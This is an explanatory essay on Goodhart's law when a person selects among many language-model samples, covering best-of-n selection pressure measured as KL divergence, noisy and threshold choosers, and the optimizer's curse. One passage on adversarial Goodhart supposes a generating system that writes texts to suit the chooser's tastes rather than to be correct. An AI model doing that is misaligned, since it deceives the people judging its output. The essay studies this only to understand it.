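# Goodhart's law when a person picks the best of many model-written texts

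## In what sense is a person who picks among sampled texts an optimizer?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people start choosing by it. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in a 1970s paper on monetary policy, and writers have since applied it to school tests, company bonuses and machine learning. It may also apply when a person asks a language model for many versions of a text, reads them and keeps the one that seems best. This person, the chooser, wants a good text but has only an impression of each version to go by, and a text can impress without being good.

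### How one prompt gives many texts

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce a passage, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the prompt, feeds the longer text back in and repeats. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes this loop for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Because every token is drawn at random, a second run on the same prompt soon departs from the first, and the two texts keep diverging since each token depends on the ones before it. Runs mostly diverge where the probability is spread over many tokens, and rarely where only one continuation makes sense, since the top token there often gets more than 99% of the probability.

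How much the samples differ also depends on how the developer trained the model. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers turn base models into chat assistants by training them further on example answers and on people's judgements of answers, which makes the samples more alike. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on 200 questions, with ten answers to each, and grouped answers that shared enough of their word pairs. The base model's answers fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the tuned model's into 3.58. All ten tuned answers fell into a single group on 28.5% of the questions, against 1% for the base model. Two paraphrases of one idea can share few word pairs, so a reader would probably find fewer than nine distinct ideas in ten base-model answers. But *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found the same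 pattern when it measured similarity in meaning across fifty samples per prompt. The samples had already become more alike after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers.

Base models produce more varied text than tuned models, but its quality is lower. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) sampled ten outputs per prompt from the base and tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, on open-ended requests. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that, in this comparison, the base model's outputs were 3.15 times more diverse and the tuned model's scored 5.95 times higher on quality. A single base-model sample is usually poor, so people who like these models read many samples and keep few.

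### Curation and the cyborgism proposal

Reynolds and McDonell built a writing tool around this habit. It displays the continuations of a text as branches of a tree, and the writer can go back to any fork and ask for more. Five test users wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages of stories with GPT-3. Reynolds and McDonell noticed that some designs let a person arrive at a coherent and interesting passage "through curation alone". They thought this too passive and wanted tools that encouraged people to edit. Loom, by the pseudonymous researcher janus, is the best-known tool of this kind.

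In *Cyborgism*, Kees and janus (2023) propose a research programme based on this practice. They want to speed up work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, without relying on autonomous AI agents, which they consider dangerous. They argue that a base model has no preferences that pull its text in any direction. It loses track of what it was saying and contradicts itself, which makes it a bad assistant, but a person who discards the bad continuations can supply the missing direction and is then "the only one steering". They favour base models for their varied output. The maker of a mass-market chatbot worries about its worst answers and wants them all to be similar, but a person who keeps only the best answer benefits from variety.

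janus describes the routine in an appendix: generate N completions, choose one, go on from there, and choose again, usually within a paragraph. N is below five on average and climbs past a hundred when nothing good turns up, because janus stops at the first completions that are good enough. The first thing GPT-3 produced, janus reports, was typically far below what it could produce with luck or patience. Curation also did more than weed out errors: it "can apply selection pressure to any properties that vary across completions".

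This is the testimony of one very practised user, and Kees and janus admit that much of their evidence is anecdotal. janus also says that GPT-3 had helped little with alignment research directly, and more with learning how such models behave. The account establishes that the human chooses, but not how well, because it doesn't distinguish completions that were better from those that seemed better to janus. That difference may hardly matter for fiction written for one's own pleasure, but it matters for research.

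### Picking as a form of optimization

People call things as different as a guided missile and natural selection "optimizers". Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) sorts them into two clusters. A control process, such as the missile, follows a single path through the world and has to act well along it. A selection process evaluates each of a number of explicit options and outputs one. Trying an option does not change how good the others are, and only the final output counts.

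A person with forty printed samples on the desk is plainly running a selection process, and a weak one. Demski's most basic example is a filter, which accepts some elements and rejects the rest, and its weakness is that it works only once. Natural selection gets much further because the survivors of one round produce the candidates for the next. The simplest procedure for a chooser is best-of-n: draw n samples independently and keep the one with the highest score, here the strongest impression. It makes a single pass, and the chooser can never end up with anything better than the best text in the batch. (A Loom user who continues from each pick makes many passes, and each choice then shapes the next samples.)

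Treating the choice as selection also provides a baseline because, as Demski points out, the output of a selection process can be compared with a randomly chosen element. Here, that element is a single sample from the model. Selection pressure is how far choosing shifts the distribution of texts away from the model's own. It is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A person given only one sample has no choice to make, so the selection pressure is zero.

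So the chooser is an optimizer, though a modest one. Unlike the process in Demski's central example, which gets direct feedback on how good each option is, the chooser has only an impression of each text's quality.

### A researcher and forty explanations

Suppose a researcher finds that a catalyst works better after a week in damp air and doesn't know why. She gives her notes to a base model, samples n explanations, say forty, and keeps the one that reads best. Her goal is a correct explanation, but she chooses by a proxy, her impression of each text. The two are related because she has some sense of which explanations are hopeless, but she makes her choice before running the experiment that could show whether it is correct.

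Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe such situations with a goal G and a metric M, each of which assigns a number to every possible state of affairs. The person cares about G and can act only on M. In their simplest model M equals G plus random noise. For a human reader it is useful to split the error in two:

impression = correctness + reader bias + reader noise

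Correctness here is a matter of degree, since an explanation can get the mechanism right and a detail wrong. Reader noise is error in a reader's impression that would change if she read the same text again. For example, the researcher may have been tired by the thirtieth explanation, or have read a mediocre one right after a terrible one. Reader bias is a stable preference for features that don't make a text better for the goal, as when she favors a confident tone.

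The chooser can reduce the noise in her impressions by rereading on another day and averaging the two, but this doesn't reduce her bias. Bias, unlike noise, depends on the text itself, so a biased chooser will pick texts that resemble each other. Bias can be hard to distinguish from judgement. She might prefer explanations with a single mechanism because she has long experience of a field where such explanations tend to be right. In that case, only the part of her preference that goes beyond what her experience supports is bias.

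### The four variants of Goodhart's law

The popular wording of the law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's original version was about statistical regularities, which he expected to collapse once someone used them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant, extending an earlier essay by Garrabrant, say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four ways this can happen. In their basic set-up, the person fixes a threshold and accepts whatever scores above it. This is close to what janus does, whereas in best-of-n a text has to outscore the other samples in its batch.

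Regressional Goodhart means that selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its error, so the pick is worse than it looks. The explanation that reads best out of forty probably owes some of its lead to a generous reading or to the researcher's tastes, and is on average less correct than she thinks. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, this effect occurs with any inexact metric. It is mild, though, since in their simple model states with a high metric value M still have a higher goal value G, on average, than states in general.

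Extremal Goodhart is a harsher form of the law, in which selection reaches unusual cases where the ordinary link between proxy and goal no longer holds. Among forty sampled explanations, a clearer one may well be more likely to be true, but the most impressive of ten thousand may stand out because it omits every measurement that doesn't fit. The link can fail because the person's rule of thumb was a good approximation only in the ordinary range, or because the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Wind speed, for instance, varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above a certain layer of the atmosphere.

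Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it, and gets the feature without the quality. For example, the researcher notices that correct explanations often contain exact figures, so she asks for exact figures in her prompt, and the model invents them. Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal effects, but it doesn't change the texts, so causal Goodhart arises only when the person choosing also rewrites the prompt or edits a text.

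Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent, with different goals, that exploits the proxy. If the explanations came from a system that stood to gain from being picked, it could write them to suit the researcher's tastes, whether or not the chemistry was right. Such an agent can make its own goal correlate with the error in the metric, so that the researcher advances that goal by selecting for high scores. A base model is a poor example of such an agent if, as Kees and janus hold, it has no goals of its own.

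Reader bias can have a regressional or an extremal effect. Manheim and Garrabrant consider a metric that depends on both the goal and another cause, which the person ignores. If that cause varies in the way the person already expects errors to vary, it adds to the regressional effect, but if it varies differently or acts nonlinearly, the result is extremal. The researcher's preference for confident texts could have either effect. In ordinary samples it might be a harmless extra source of error, but the most confident texts may be confident because they ignore the evidence.

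### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's original essay, denies that the regressional variant is an instance of Goodhart's law. Choosing by a proxy that is imperfect but rises steadily with the goal will miss the very best option. However, the proxy was already imperfect before anyone chose by it, and it is no worse a measure at the top of the range. The reply proposes reserving the law for whatever goes wrong beyond this unavoidable error. Manheim and Garrabrant grant in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

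The reply's second complaint is that "adversarial" is defined in terms of agents and the other three variants in terms of statistics, which makes it hard to show that the four cover every case without overlapping. The reply's author has largely accepted this. Manheim answers that failures involving several agents are fundamentally single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. Mateusz proposes a different scheme in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, so the four variants are best treated as a convenient vocabulary.

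The complaint about the regressional variant matters more here because it affects whether Goodhart's law applies to the person choosing. If the researcher's only problem is that her pick is somewhat worse than it looks, then on the narrow reading the law does not apply to her, because she still made the right choice and was only too optimistic about it.

The remaining questions are which of the four effects actually occur when a person picks among sampled texts, and whether they get worse as n grows. A comment on Manheim's *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* argues that a longer search isn't necessarily harder optimization, because it may only be less efficient, and that the warning sign is an extreme score. The effects can get worse in two ways. The gap between how good the pick seems and how good it is may widen while the pick itself keeps improving. Or the pick may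 deteriorate while its score still rises, which is called overoptimization, and in that case the researcher would have done better to read fewer explanations.

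## Does selection pressure grow with the number of samples?

With best-of-n, selection pressure grows only logarithmically with the number of samples, so each doubling of the number adds about the same amount of pressure. This assumes the scorer ranks every text without error and always picks the top one. People misjudge texts, sometimes pick the second best, and often stop early, all of which changes how pressure depends on the number of texts they read.

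### KL divergence

Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes the text y, and q(y) the probability that the chooser ends up with y. The KL divergence of q from p is

KL = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)]

where the sum runs over all the texts the model could write. The ratio q(y)/p(y) is the factor by which choosing has made the text more likely. The formula averages the logarithm of this factor over the texts that the chooser ends up with. The result is zero if choosing changes nothing and positive otherwise. It comes out in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with logarithms to base 2.

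Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler published KL divergence in 1951. As QuantEcon's *Statistical Divergence Measures* explains, they used the logarithm of the ratio to measure the information a single draw gives for telling two distributions apart. Suppose a colleague hands you one of the researcher's explanations of her catalyst without saying whether it is her pick or a random sample. The log ratio is the strength of the evidence that it is her pick, and KL divergence is the average strength of that evidence when the text is her pick.

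If a chooser discards the worse half of everything the model could write and takes a random text from the rest, every surviving text becomes twice as likely as before, so the KL divergence is ln 2, which is 0.69 nats or one bit. If only the top 1% survives, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. In *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022), an OpenAI blog post, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao show that if someone samples until a text falls in a given set, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that a single sample falls in that set.

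KL divergence measures how far the distribution has moved, but not in which direction. By this measure, someone who always keeps the worst of forty texts applies as much selection pressure as someone who always keeps the best.

### The formula for best-of-n

A text's rank is the probability that the chooser would prefer it to a new sample from the model. A text with rank 0.9 beats 90% of the model's samples. A random sample is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 1, so the ranks of n samples are independent and uniformly distributed. The chooser picks the text with the highest rank.

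The largest of n such numbers is below v only if all of them are, which has probability vⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the pick's rank, n·vⁿ⁻¹, while the density for a single sample is 1 everywhere. So choosing makes a text of rank v more likely by the factor n·vⁿ⁻¹. With forty samples, a text at the very top becomes forty times as likely, and one in the middle becomes less than a billionth as likely. Putting the density into the definition of KL divergence gives

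KL = ∫₀¹ n·vⁿ⁻¹ ln(n·vⁿ⁻¹) dv = ln n + (n − 1)·(average of ln v for the pick) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

because the average of ln v for the pick is −1/n.

Selection pressure grows roughly as ln n with the number of samples n, according to the OpenAI post. Picking the best of n texts is like taking a random text from the top 1/n of the model's output, which would give exactly ln n. The true value is a little lower because the best of n texts often falls short of the top 1/n. For instance, 37% of batches of a hundred contain no text from the top 1%.

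| Samples (n) | Pressure in nats | Pressure in bits | Nats added by one more sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.02 | 0.086 |
| 40 | 2.71 | 3.92 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 5.22 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 0.0010 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.00002 |

The third sample adds the most selection pressure, and each later one adds less than the one before. The forty-first adds about a tenth as much as the third. Doubling a batch of n samples adds ln 2 − 1/(2n) nats, which quickly approaches one bit as n grows. Going from forty explanations to eighty adds 0.68 nats, about as much as the researcher got from reading four instead of one.

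The last row of the table comes from a comparison in the OpenAI post. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to produce texts with high scores. In settings such as summarization, this typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats. Reading 60,000 explanations at two minutes each would take 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, so no one will apply that much pressure in a single pick. But a human chooser isn't necessarily safe below 10 nats. OpenAI warns in the post that "not all nats are equal", since best-of-n gets more out of each nat than reinforcement learning does when the total is small.

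How good the pick seems to the chooser rises even more slowly than the pressure. Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the average score can rise at most in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. If the chooser's impressions follow a bell curve, the pick can seem at most √(2·KL) standard deviations better than an average sample. This limit is 2.3 standard deviations for forty samples, 3.4 for a thousand and 4.5 for 60,000.

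The effect of selection also depends on the length of the texts. Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, studied a simplified model in which a text has m independent parts and its score is the average of theirs. Good and bad parts tend to cancel out in a long text, so nearly all long texts score close to the average. The number of samples needed to raise the score by a given amount therefore grows exponentially with m. The authors acknowledge that the parts of a real text are not independent, but it is plausible that choosing among whole essays raises the score less than choosing among single sentences.

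### Why naming one of four texts takes two bits

Selection can also be measured by the number of bits it takes to say which text someone picked, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits for a choice among four. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, the writer Gwern counts this way to estimate how much information he put into an illustration made with the image generator Midjourney, a process he compares to selecting text from a language model. He chose the best of four images in each of five to ten rounds, at under 2 bits a round, which gives under 20 bits for the selection. He regards these figures as upper bounds because his choices were probably quite predictable. The table above counts differently and gives only 0.92 bits for a choice among four.

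The figures differ because the two bits describe all four texts. If you learn that the researcher picked the third explanation, you know that it is probably good and that the other three impressed her less. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives an identity by which the information one variable carries about another is the KL divergence between the second variable's distribution with and without knowledge of the first. Here, the two bits measure how much the distribution of the whole batch shifts once you know which text won.

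That shift has two parts, one from the winner and one from the losers. If the winner has rank v, each loser must rank below v. A random text does so with probability v, so each loser contributes −ln v nats. The average of −ln v is 1/n, so the n − 1 losers together contribute (n − 1)/n nats, which is the term that the best-of-n formula subtracts from ln n. With four texts, the losers contribute 0.75 nats, or 1.08 bits, which leaves 0.92 bits for the winner.

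The chooser discards the losers, so only the winner's part affects the text she ends up with. The losers' part is always less than one nat (about 1.44 bits), so the two counts differ proportionally more in small batches. Choosing among a thousand texts takes 9.97 bits and shifts the distribution by 8.52 bits, while choosing between two takes one bit and shifts it by only 0.28 bits. Gwern asks how much information the process extracts from the person, and the larger count is the right measure of that. But applying it to each choice in Loom would overstate the selection pressure in each round by a factor of two or more.

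### When the formula is only an upper bound

The derivation assumes that each text sits at a single point on the scale of ranks. But a language model gives every text it can write a positive probability, so each text occupies a short stretch of the scale. The OpenAI post says the formula holds only if no single outcome has positive probability, but later papers treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that it is only an upper bound.

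The counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which the scorer prefers. Best-of-n returns the worse output only when all n samples are that output, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. With ten samples, the pick is almost always the better output, and the KL divergence is 0.685 nats. More samples can barely increase the divergence, because an output with probability one half can at most become twice as likely, which limits the divergence to ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The formula gives 1.40 nats for ten samples and grows without bound as n increases.

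The general proof uses the same idea. Each text occupies a stretch of ranks, and the density n·vⁿ⁻¹ rises across that stretch. The formula counts this rise as part of the shift, but the rise doesn't affect what the chooser gets, because every rank in the stretch belongs to the same text. Replacing the density with its average over the stretch removes the rise and can only lower the KL divergence.

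The size of the formula's error depends on how likely the model is to repeat itself. Beirami and colleagues show that if no text has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. It is therefore nearly exact when n²δ is far below 1, which means that the same text is unlikely to appear twice in a batch. For example, if every passage is 200 tokens long and no token ever has a probability above 90%, then no passage has a probability above 0.9²⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion. For forty samples, the formula is then too high by at most a few millionths of a nat.

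For short factual answers, the formula overestimates the pressure even when n is small. In tests on Gemma 9B, a chat model from Google, its estimate for the prompt "What is the capital of France?" was far too high at about twenty samples. When all possible outputs are equally likely, the pressure levels off once n is about as large as their number. When the probabilities are unequal, it can also rise in steps. Beirami and colleagues constructed a case with 200 outputs, of which the best three had probabilities of one in 100,000, one in 1,000 and one in ten. Pressure flattened out, then began to rise again at around a thousand samples, when the second-best output started to appear, and again at around 100,000, when the best did. In every case, the pressure can't exceed minus the logarithm of the probability of the best output.

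Ties have a similar effect. If a chooser sorts texts only into usable and useless, and picks a usable one at random, the two-output example applies even if every text is different. If half the samples are usable, her selection pressure can't exceed ln 2. Selection pressure is also limited when a tuned model's answers are all paraphrases of each other and she has no preference among them. So the formula fits best when someone with fine-grained preferences reads long samples from a base model, which is how people use Loom.

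Beirami and colleagues also calculated how often the same scorer would rate the pick above a fresh sample. If n samples form the batch and one more is drawn separately, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so the batch contains the best one with probability n/(n + 1). Ties can only lower this figure, so it is another upper bound. It is 80% for four samples, 97.6% for forty and 99.9% for a thousand. After reading forty explanations, the researcher has about one chance in 41 of liking the next one better than her pick. These figures measure which explanation she prefers and don't show whether the pick is more often correct.

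### A reader whose impressions vary

So far we have assumed that the scorer gives the same text the same score every time, but the researcher's scores vary because of reader noise. Averaging out that noise leaves the text's stable appeal, which is correctness plus reader bias. When she keeps the explanation that impressed her most, she selects partly for stable appeal and partly for having been read at a favorable moment.

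The distribution of her impressions shifts by the full ln n − (n − 1)/n, but the distribution of texts shifts by less. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same procedure to two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them, even if the procedure involves chance. Here the two distributions are those of winning impressions and ordinary ones, and the procedure goes from an impression to the text behind it. A given impression could have come from an excellent text on a bad day or a mediocre one on a good day, and the procedure is the same for both distributions because those odds don't depend on whether the impression won. So the texts can't shift by more than the formula gives. Mroueh uses this inequality to prove the best-of-n bound, and his proof covers cases where a score determines only the probability of each text.

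If stable appeal and noise both follow bell curves, one can say how much of the shift is lost. Makur and Zheng (2015), in *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences*, discuss the largest fraction of a KL divergence that can survive a given procedure. For a bell-shaped variable with bell-shaped noise, this fraction is the squared correlation between the noisy and the noise-free value. If r is the correlation between the researcher's impressions and the stable appeal of the texts, then

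shift in the texts ≤ r² · [ln n − (n − 1)/n]

and for large n the shift grows like r² ln n. One can see why from the geometry of the bell curve. The winning impression lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. The appeal of the text behind it lies on average r times as many of its own standard deviations above the average, and moving a bell curve by d standard deviations takes d²/2 nats.

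The researcher could estimate r² by rating the same explanations on two days, far enough apart that she forgets her first ratings, and calculating the correlation between the two sets. If r² is 0.5, choosing among forty explanations exerts at most 1.36 nats of selection pressure, slightly less than choosing among ten would without noise. If r² is 0.25, choosing among a thousand exerts about as much pressure as choosing among eleven would without noise. Even these figures assume that she reads the last explanation as carefully as the first, which someone with a fixed amount of time can't do for a thousand explanations.

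Reader bias doesn't reduce the selection pressure, because it is part of the stable appeal. Someone with rigid and mistaken tastes may have an r close to 1 and apply nearly the full pressure of the formula, much of it in favor of a confident tone. Rereading raises r, so a more careful reader also applies more pressure. She usually wants this, but it also strengthens the effect of her biases.

### A reader who sometimes takes the second best

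In the bell-curve model noise slows the growth of selection pressure but never stops it. Under another common model of imperfect choice the pressure levels off. Here the chooser picks text i from the batch with probability

e^(β·aᵢ) / (e^(β·a₁) + … + e^(β·aₙ))

where a is the appeal of a text and β measures how sharply the chooser discriminates. This rule is called softmax. With β at zero the choice is random, so there is no selection, and as β grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues call it soft best-of-n. They proposed it as a way for a program to choose among samples, and they did not test it as a description of people.

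As n grows, the sum in the denominator comes ever closer to n times the average of e^(β·a) over everything the model writes. The number of samples then drops out, and the chance of ending up with the text y tends to

p(y)·e^(β·a(y)) / (average of e^(β·a))

which is called a tilted distribution. A larger batch contains more excellent texts, but it contains more mediocre ones in the same proportion, and each of those has a small chance of being the pick. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between the limit and the actual distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that no faster rate holds in general.

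Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give a bound for any number of samples. If R is the range of possible appeal, from the worst text to the best, then

KL ≤ ln [ n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−βR)) ]

For large n this bound approaches βR. A chooser with βR = 4 would prefer the best possible text to the worst with odds of 55 to 1 if she saw only those two. Her selection pressure can't exceed 4 nats, however many samples she reads, whereas an error-free chooser exceeds 4 nats before reading 200 samples. The best-of-n formula also limits her selection pressure, and for small batches it gives the tighter bound.

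The two models give different results for very large n because their noise has different distributions. Softmax is equivalent to adding Gumbel-distributed noise to each β·a and taking the highest total. Large positive errors are much more common under a Gumbel distribution than under a bell curve. The largest error in a batch grows in proportion to ln n, while the appeal of the best text grows only in proportion to √(ln n) if appeal follows a bell curve. Beyond some point, extra samples mainly supply more texts that the reader badly overrates. So whether a person's selection pressure levels off depends on how often she makes very large mistakes in a text's favor. If her errors are all moderate, the pressure keeps growing with n, though slowly.

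### A reader who stops at the first acceptable text

Many people, like janus, stop reading once they find a text that is good enough. Beirami and colleagues analyze the simplest version of this habit, in which the reader looks at one sample at a time and keeps the first whose score reaches a fixed bar. Let w be the share of samples that reach it. Choosing rules out everything below the bar and makes everything above it 1/w times as likely, so the selection pressure is exactly

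KL = ln(1/w) = −ln(acceptance rate)

A reader who accepts a fraction w of texts reads 1/w of them on average. If she accepts one in five, she reads five on average and applies 1.61 nats of selection pressure. She may accept the first text or have to read thirty, but the pressure is the same, because the length of the search depends on luck and doesn't affect which of the acceptable texts she finds. Even if she reads forty, she still applies 1.61 nats, whereas picking the best of forty texts in best-of-n would apply 2.71.

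A long search can still be evidence of a high bar, or of a prompt to which the model rarely responds well. When the acceptance rate is unknown, Beirami and colleagues estimate the pressure from the number of texts read, M, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if the reader took the first text. After a hundred texts, the estimate is 5.2 nats. An estimate from a single search is very unreliable, but the average over many searches is correct. janus averages fewer than five completions per choice. If janus reads them one at a time against a fixed bar for each prompt, the average pressure per choice is below ln 5, or 1.6 nats.

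For the same average amount of reading, accepting the first text that clears a fixed bar applies more selection pressure than best-of-n. A reader who accepts one text in ten reads ten on average and applies 2.30 nats of pressure. By her own impression, her pick beats a fresh sample 95% of the time. Best-of-ten applies 1.40 nats and wins 91% of the time. At equal pressure, however, best-of-n wins more often. To apply 1.40 nats with a bar, she would accept about one text in four, and her pick would win 88% of the time.

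If a reader accepts the first text that meets her standard, making samples easier to generate doesn't increase the selection pressure unless she raises her standard in response. She may do so when she can easily generate another forty explanations. But reading them still takes effort, and if she lowers her standard after thirty disappointing texts, she applies less pressure to the one she accepts than she would have applied to the first.

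## How much of the chosen text's apparent quality is the reader's error?

If the researcher's errors in judging quality are as large as the real differences between the explanations, half of her pick's apparent lead over an average explanation is error. That share is the same whether she reads four explanations or four hundred. Reading more still gets her a better explanation on average, but it also widens the gap between how good her pick seems and how good it is. These results come from a simple model that assumes she reads the last explanation as carefully as the first, and they change when her time is short.

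### Quality plus error

Let the average sample have a quality of zero, and measure quality in standard deviations, so that about one sample in six scores above 1. Then suppose that

impression = quality + error

where quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, and the error has an average of zero and a variance of σ². This is the simple model from Manheim and Garrabrant, with reader noise and reader bias combined into a single error. A liking for confident prose fits the model if wrong explanations sound confident as often as right ones do.

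σ² depends on the texts as well as the reader, because it measures the reader's errors relative to the differences between the texts. The same person has a larger σ² when choosing among near-identical answers from a tuned model than among varied ones from a base model.

The variances of independent quantities add up, so her impressions have a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²). Let e(n) be the average of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The strongest of n impressions is then √(1 + σ²)·e(n) on average. Quality accounts for a fraction 1/(1 + σ²) of the variance in her impressions, so a text that gives an impression of x has an expected quality of x/(1 + σ²). Applying this to the strongest impression gives

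quality of the pick = e(n) / √(1 + σ²)

overestimate = σ²·e(n) / √(1 + σ²)

With σ² = 1, the averages are as follows.

| Samples (n) | How good the pick seems | How good it is | Best text in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 40 | 3.06 | 1.53 | 2.16 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

Choosing among forty texts with this much error yields about as good a text as choosing among ten with none. As n grows, the chosen text gets better, and the reader overestimates it by more. Error makes up the same share of the text's apparent lead, σ²/(1 + σ²), for every n.

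The researcher overestimates her pick even if her errors average zero at every level of quality. Her impressions of all the texts of quality 1, for example, would then average 1. But the texts that give her an impression of 2 have an average quality of only 1, because very good texts are rare and a strong impression more often comes from a fairly good text that she overrated.

Her impressions also become less useful for telling the best candidates apart. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how well a measure tracks the goal among the options that score highest on it. In the bell-curve case, the correlation falls toward zero as the cutoff rises, but so slowly that they call this a very weak form of Goodhart's law. With σ² = 1, the correlation between impression and quality is 0.71 over all texts, about 0.38 within the top tenth and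 0.30 within the top hundredth. So the researcher can trust her impressions to separate promising explanations from hopeless ones, but the order of her five favorites is mostly error. This result depends on bell-shaped errors. Heavy-tailed errors, which include huge mistakes more often, can make the pick itself worse.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision theorists described this effect long before people chose among model-written texts. Harrison and March (1984), in *Decision making and postdecision surprises*, studied the difference between a chosen option's actual value and the decision-maker's estimate of it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the tendency of the chosen option to be worth less than estimated. Even if a person's estimates are correct on average for every option, the option with the highest estimate is more likely to be one she overestimated.

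*What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) proves that when estimates are unbiased, the average surprise (true value minus estimate) can't be positive, and that it is negative whenever there is some chance that the best-looking option isn't the best one. The proof covers any distribution of values and estimates, so the curse doesn't require bell curves.

Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, because then the winner's lead is entirely error. With three such options, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook passage that gives an average of about two for thirty options. If the true mechanism appears in none of the researcher's forty explanations and they are all equally wrong, one of them will still look clearly better than the rest.

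Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but by less than Smith and Winkler first thought. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures after a reader found an error in their simulation. When the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, even though the decision-maker picks the right option 73% of the time. When the values lie two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21, not 0.05.

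The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. In the model above, too, picking the text that impresses her most is the best the researcher can do. But overestimating its quality can lead her to a bad decision later, such as spending a month testing an explanation that deserved only an afternoon.

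Vilkkumaa and Liesiö measured the curse in 5,610 highway projects in California. The state's transport department usually hired the lowest bidder, and the projects cost $2.77 billion more than the winning bids, an overrun of 11%. Some of this could be because bids are too low in general, not because of selection. To estimate that part, they used the 131 projects with only one bid, where costs exceeded bids by an estimated 2.7%. They attribute 24% of the total overrun to generally low bids and 67% to selection, and leave 9% unexplained.

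The 95% confidence interval for the share due to selection is wide, from 49% to 82%, because so few projects had a single bid. The model also treats bids as honest estimates with random errors, although contractors sometimes bid low on purpose. Still, the projects attracted fewer than six bids on average, and choosing among so few apparently had a larger effect than optimism about all of them.

Anyone who sees only how the chosen options turned out will tend to misjudge why they disappointed. In one of Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's simulations, general optimism caused 44% of the disappointment, but an analysis of the selected options alone attributed all of it to optimism. A researcher whose last five picks failed in the laboratory might likewise conclude that she is too generous to everything she reads. If she then lowers all her ratings by the same amount, she will pick the same texts as before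 and still expect too much from the best of a hundred.

### Estimating the error from agreement between readers

The size of σ² can be estimated by asking a second person to rate the same texts. If both readers have independent errors of the same variance, the correlation between their impressions is

ρ = 1 / (1 + σ²)

This is also the fraction of the pick's apparent lead that is real. Many studies report only how often two people prefer the same text out of a pair. In the bell-curve model, they do so with probability

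agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

which is 50% for unrelated impressions and 100% for identical ones. Agreement on 73% of pairs, for example, implies a ρ of 0.66 and a σ² of 0.51, so about a third of the pick's apparent lead would be error. Each reader would prefer the truly better text in 80% of pairs. This is higher than 73% because two readers can disagree when only one of them is wrong.

Recent measurements differ widely. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed on only 56.0% of the pairs. By the formula, ρ is 0.19 and σ² is 4.3, so four fifths of the apparent lead would be error. A reader with that much error who picks the best of forty arguments gets one 0.94 standard deviations above average, less than an error-free reader gets from the best of four. Some pairs were not close calls, at least by the scores a language model had given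 the arguments, yet people agreed on 58.3% of the pairs with a large difference in score and 58.4% of those with a small one.

At the other extreme, nine people rated 300 generated responses for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), and the average correlation between any two raters' scores was 0.967. That implies a σ² of 0.03, so only 3% of the apparent lead would be error. A correlation this high is more likely when the responses range from plainly good to plainly bad, and it would probably be lower among forty competent answers to one question.

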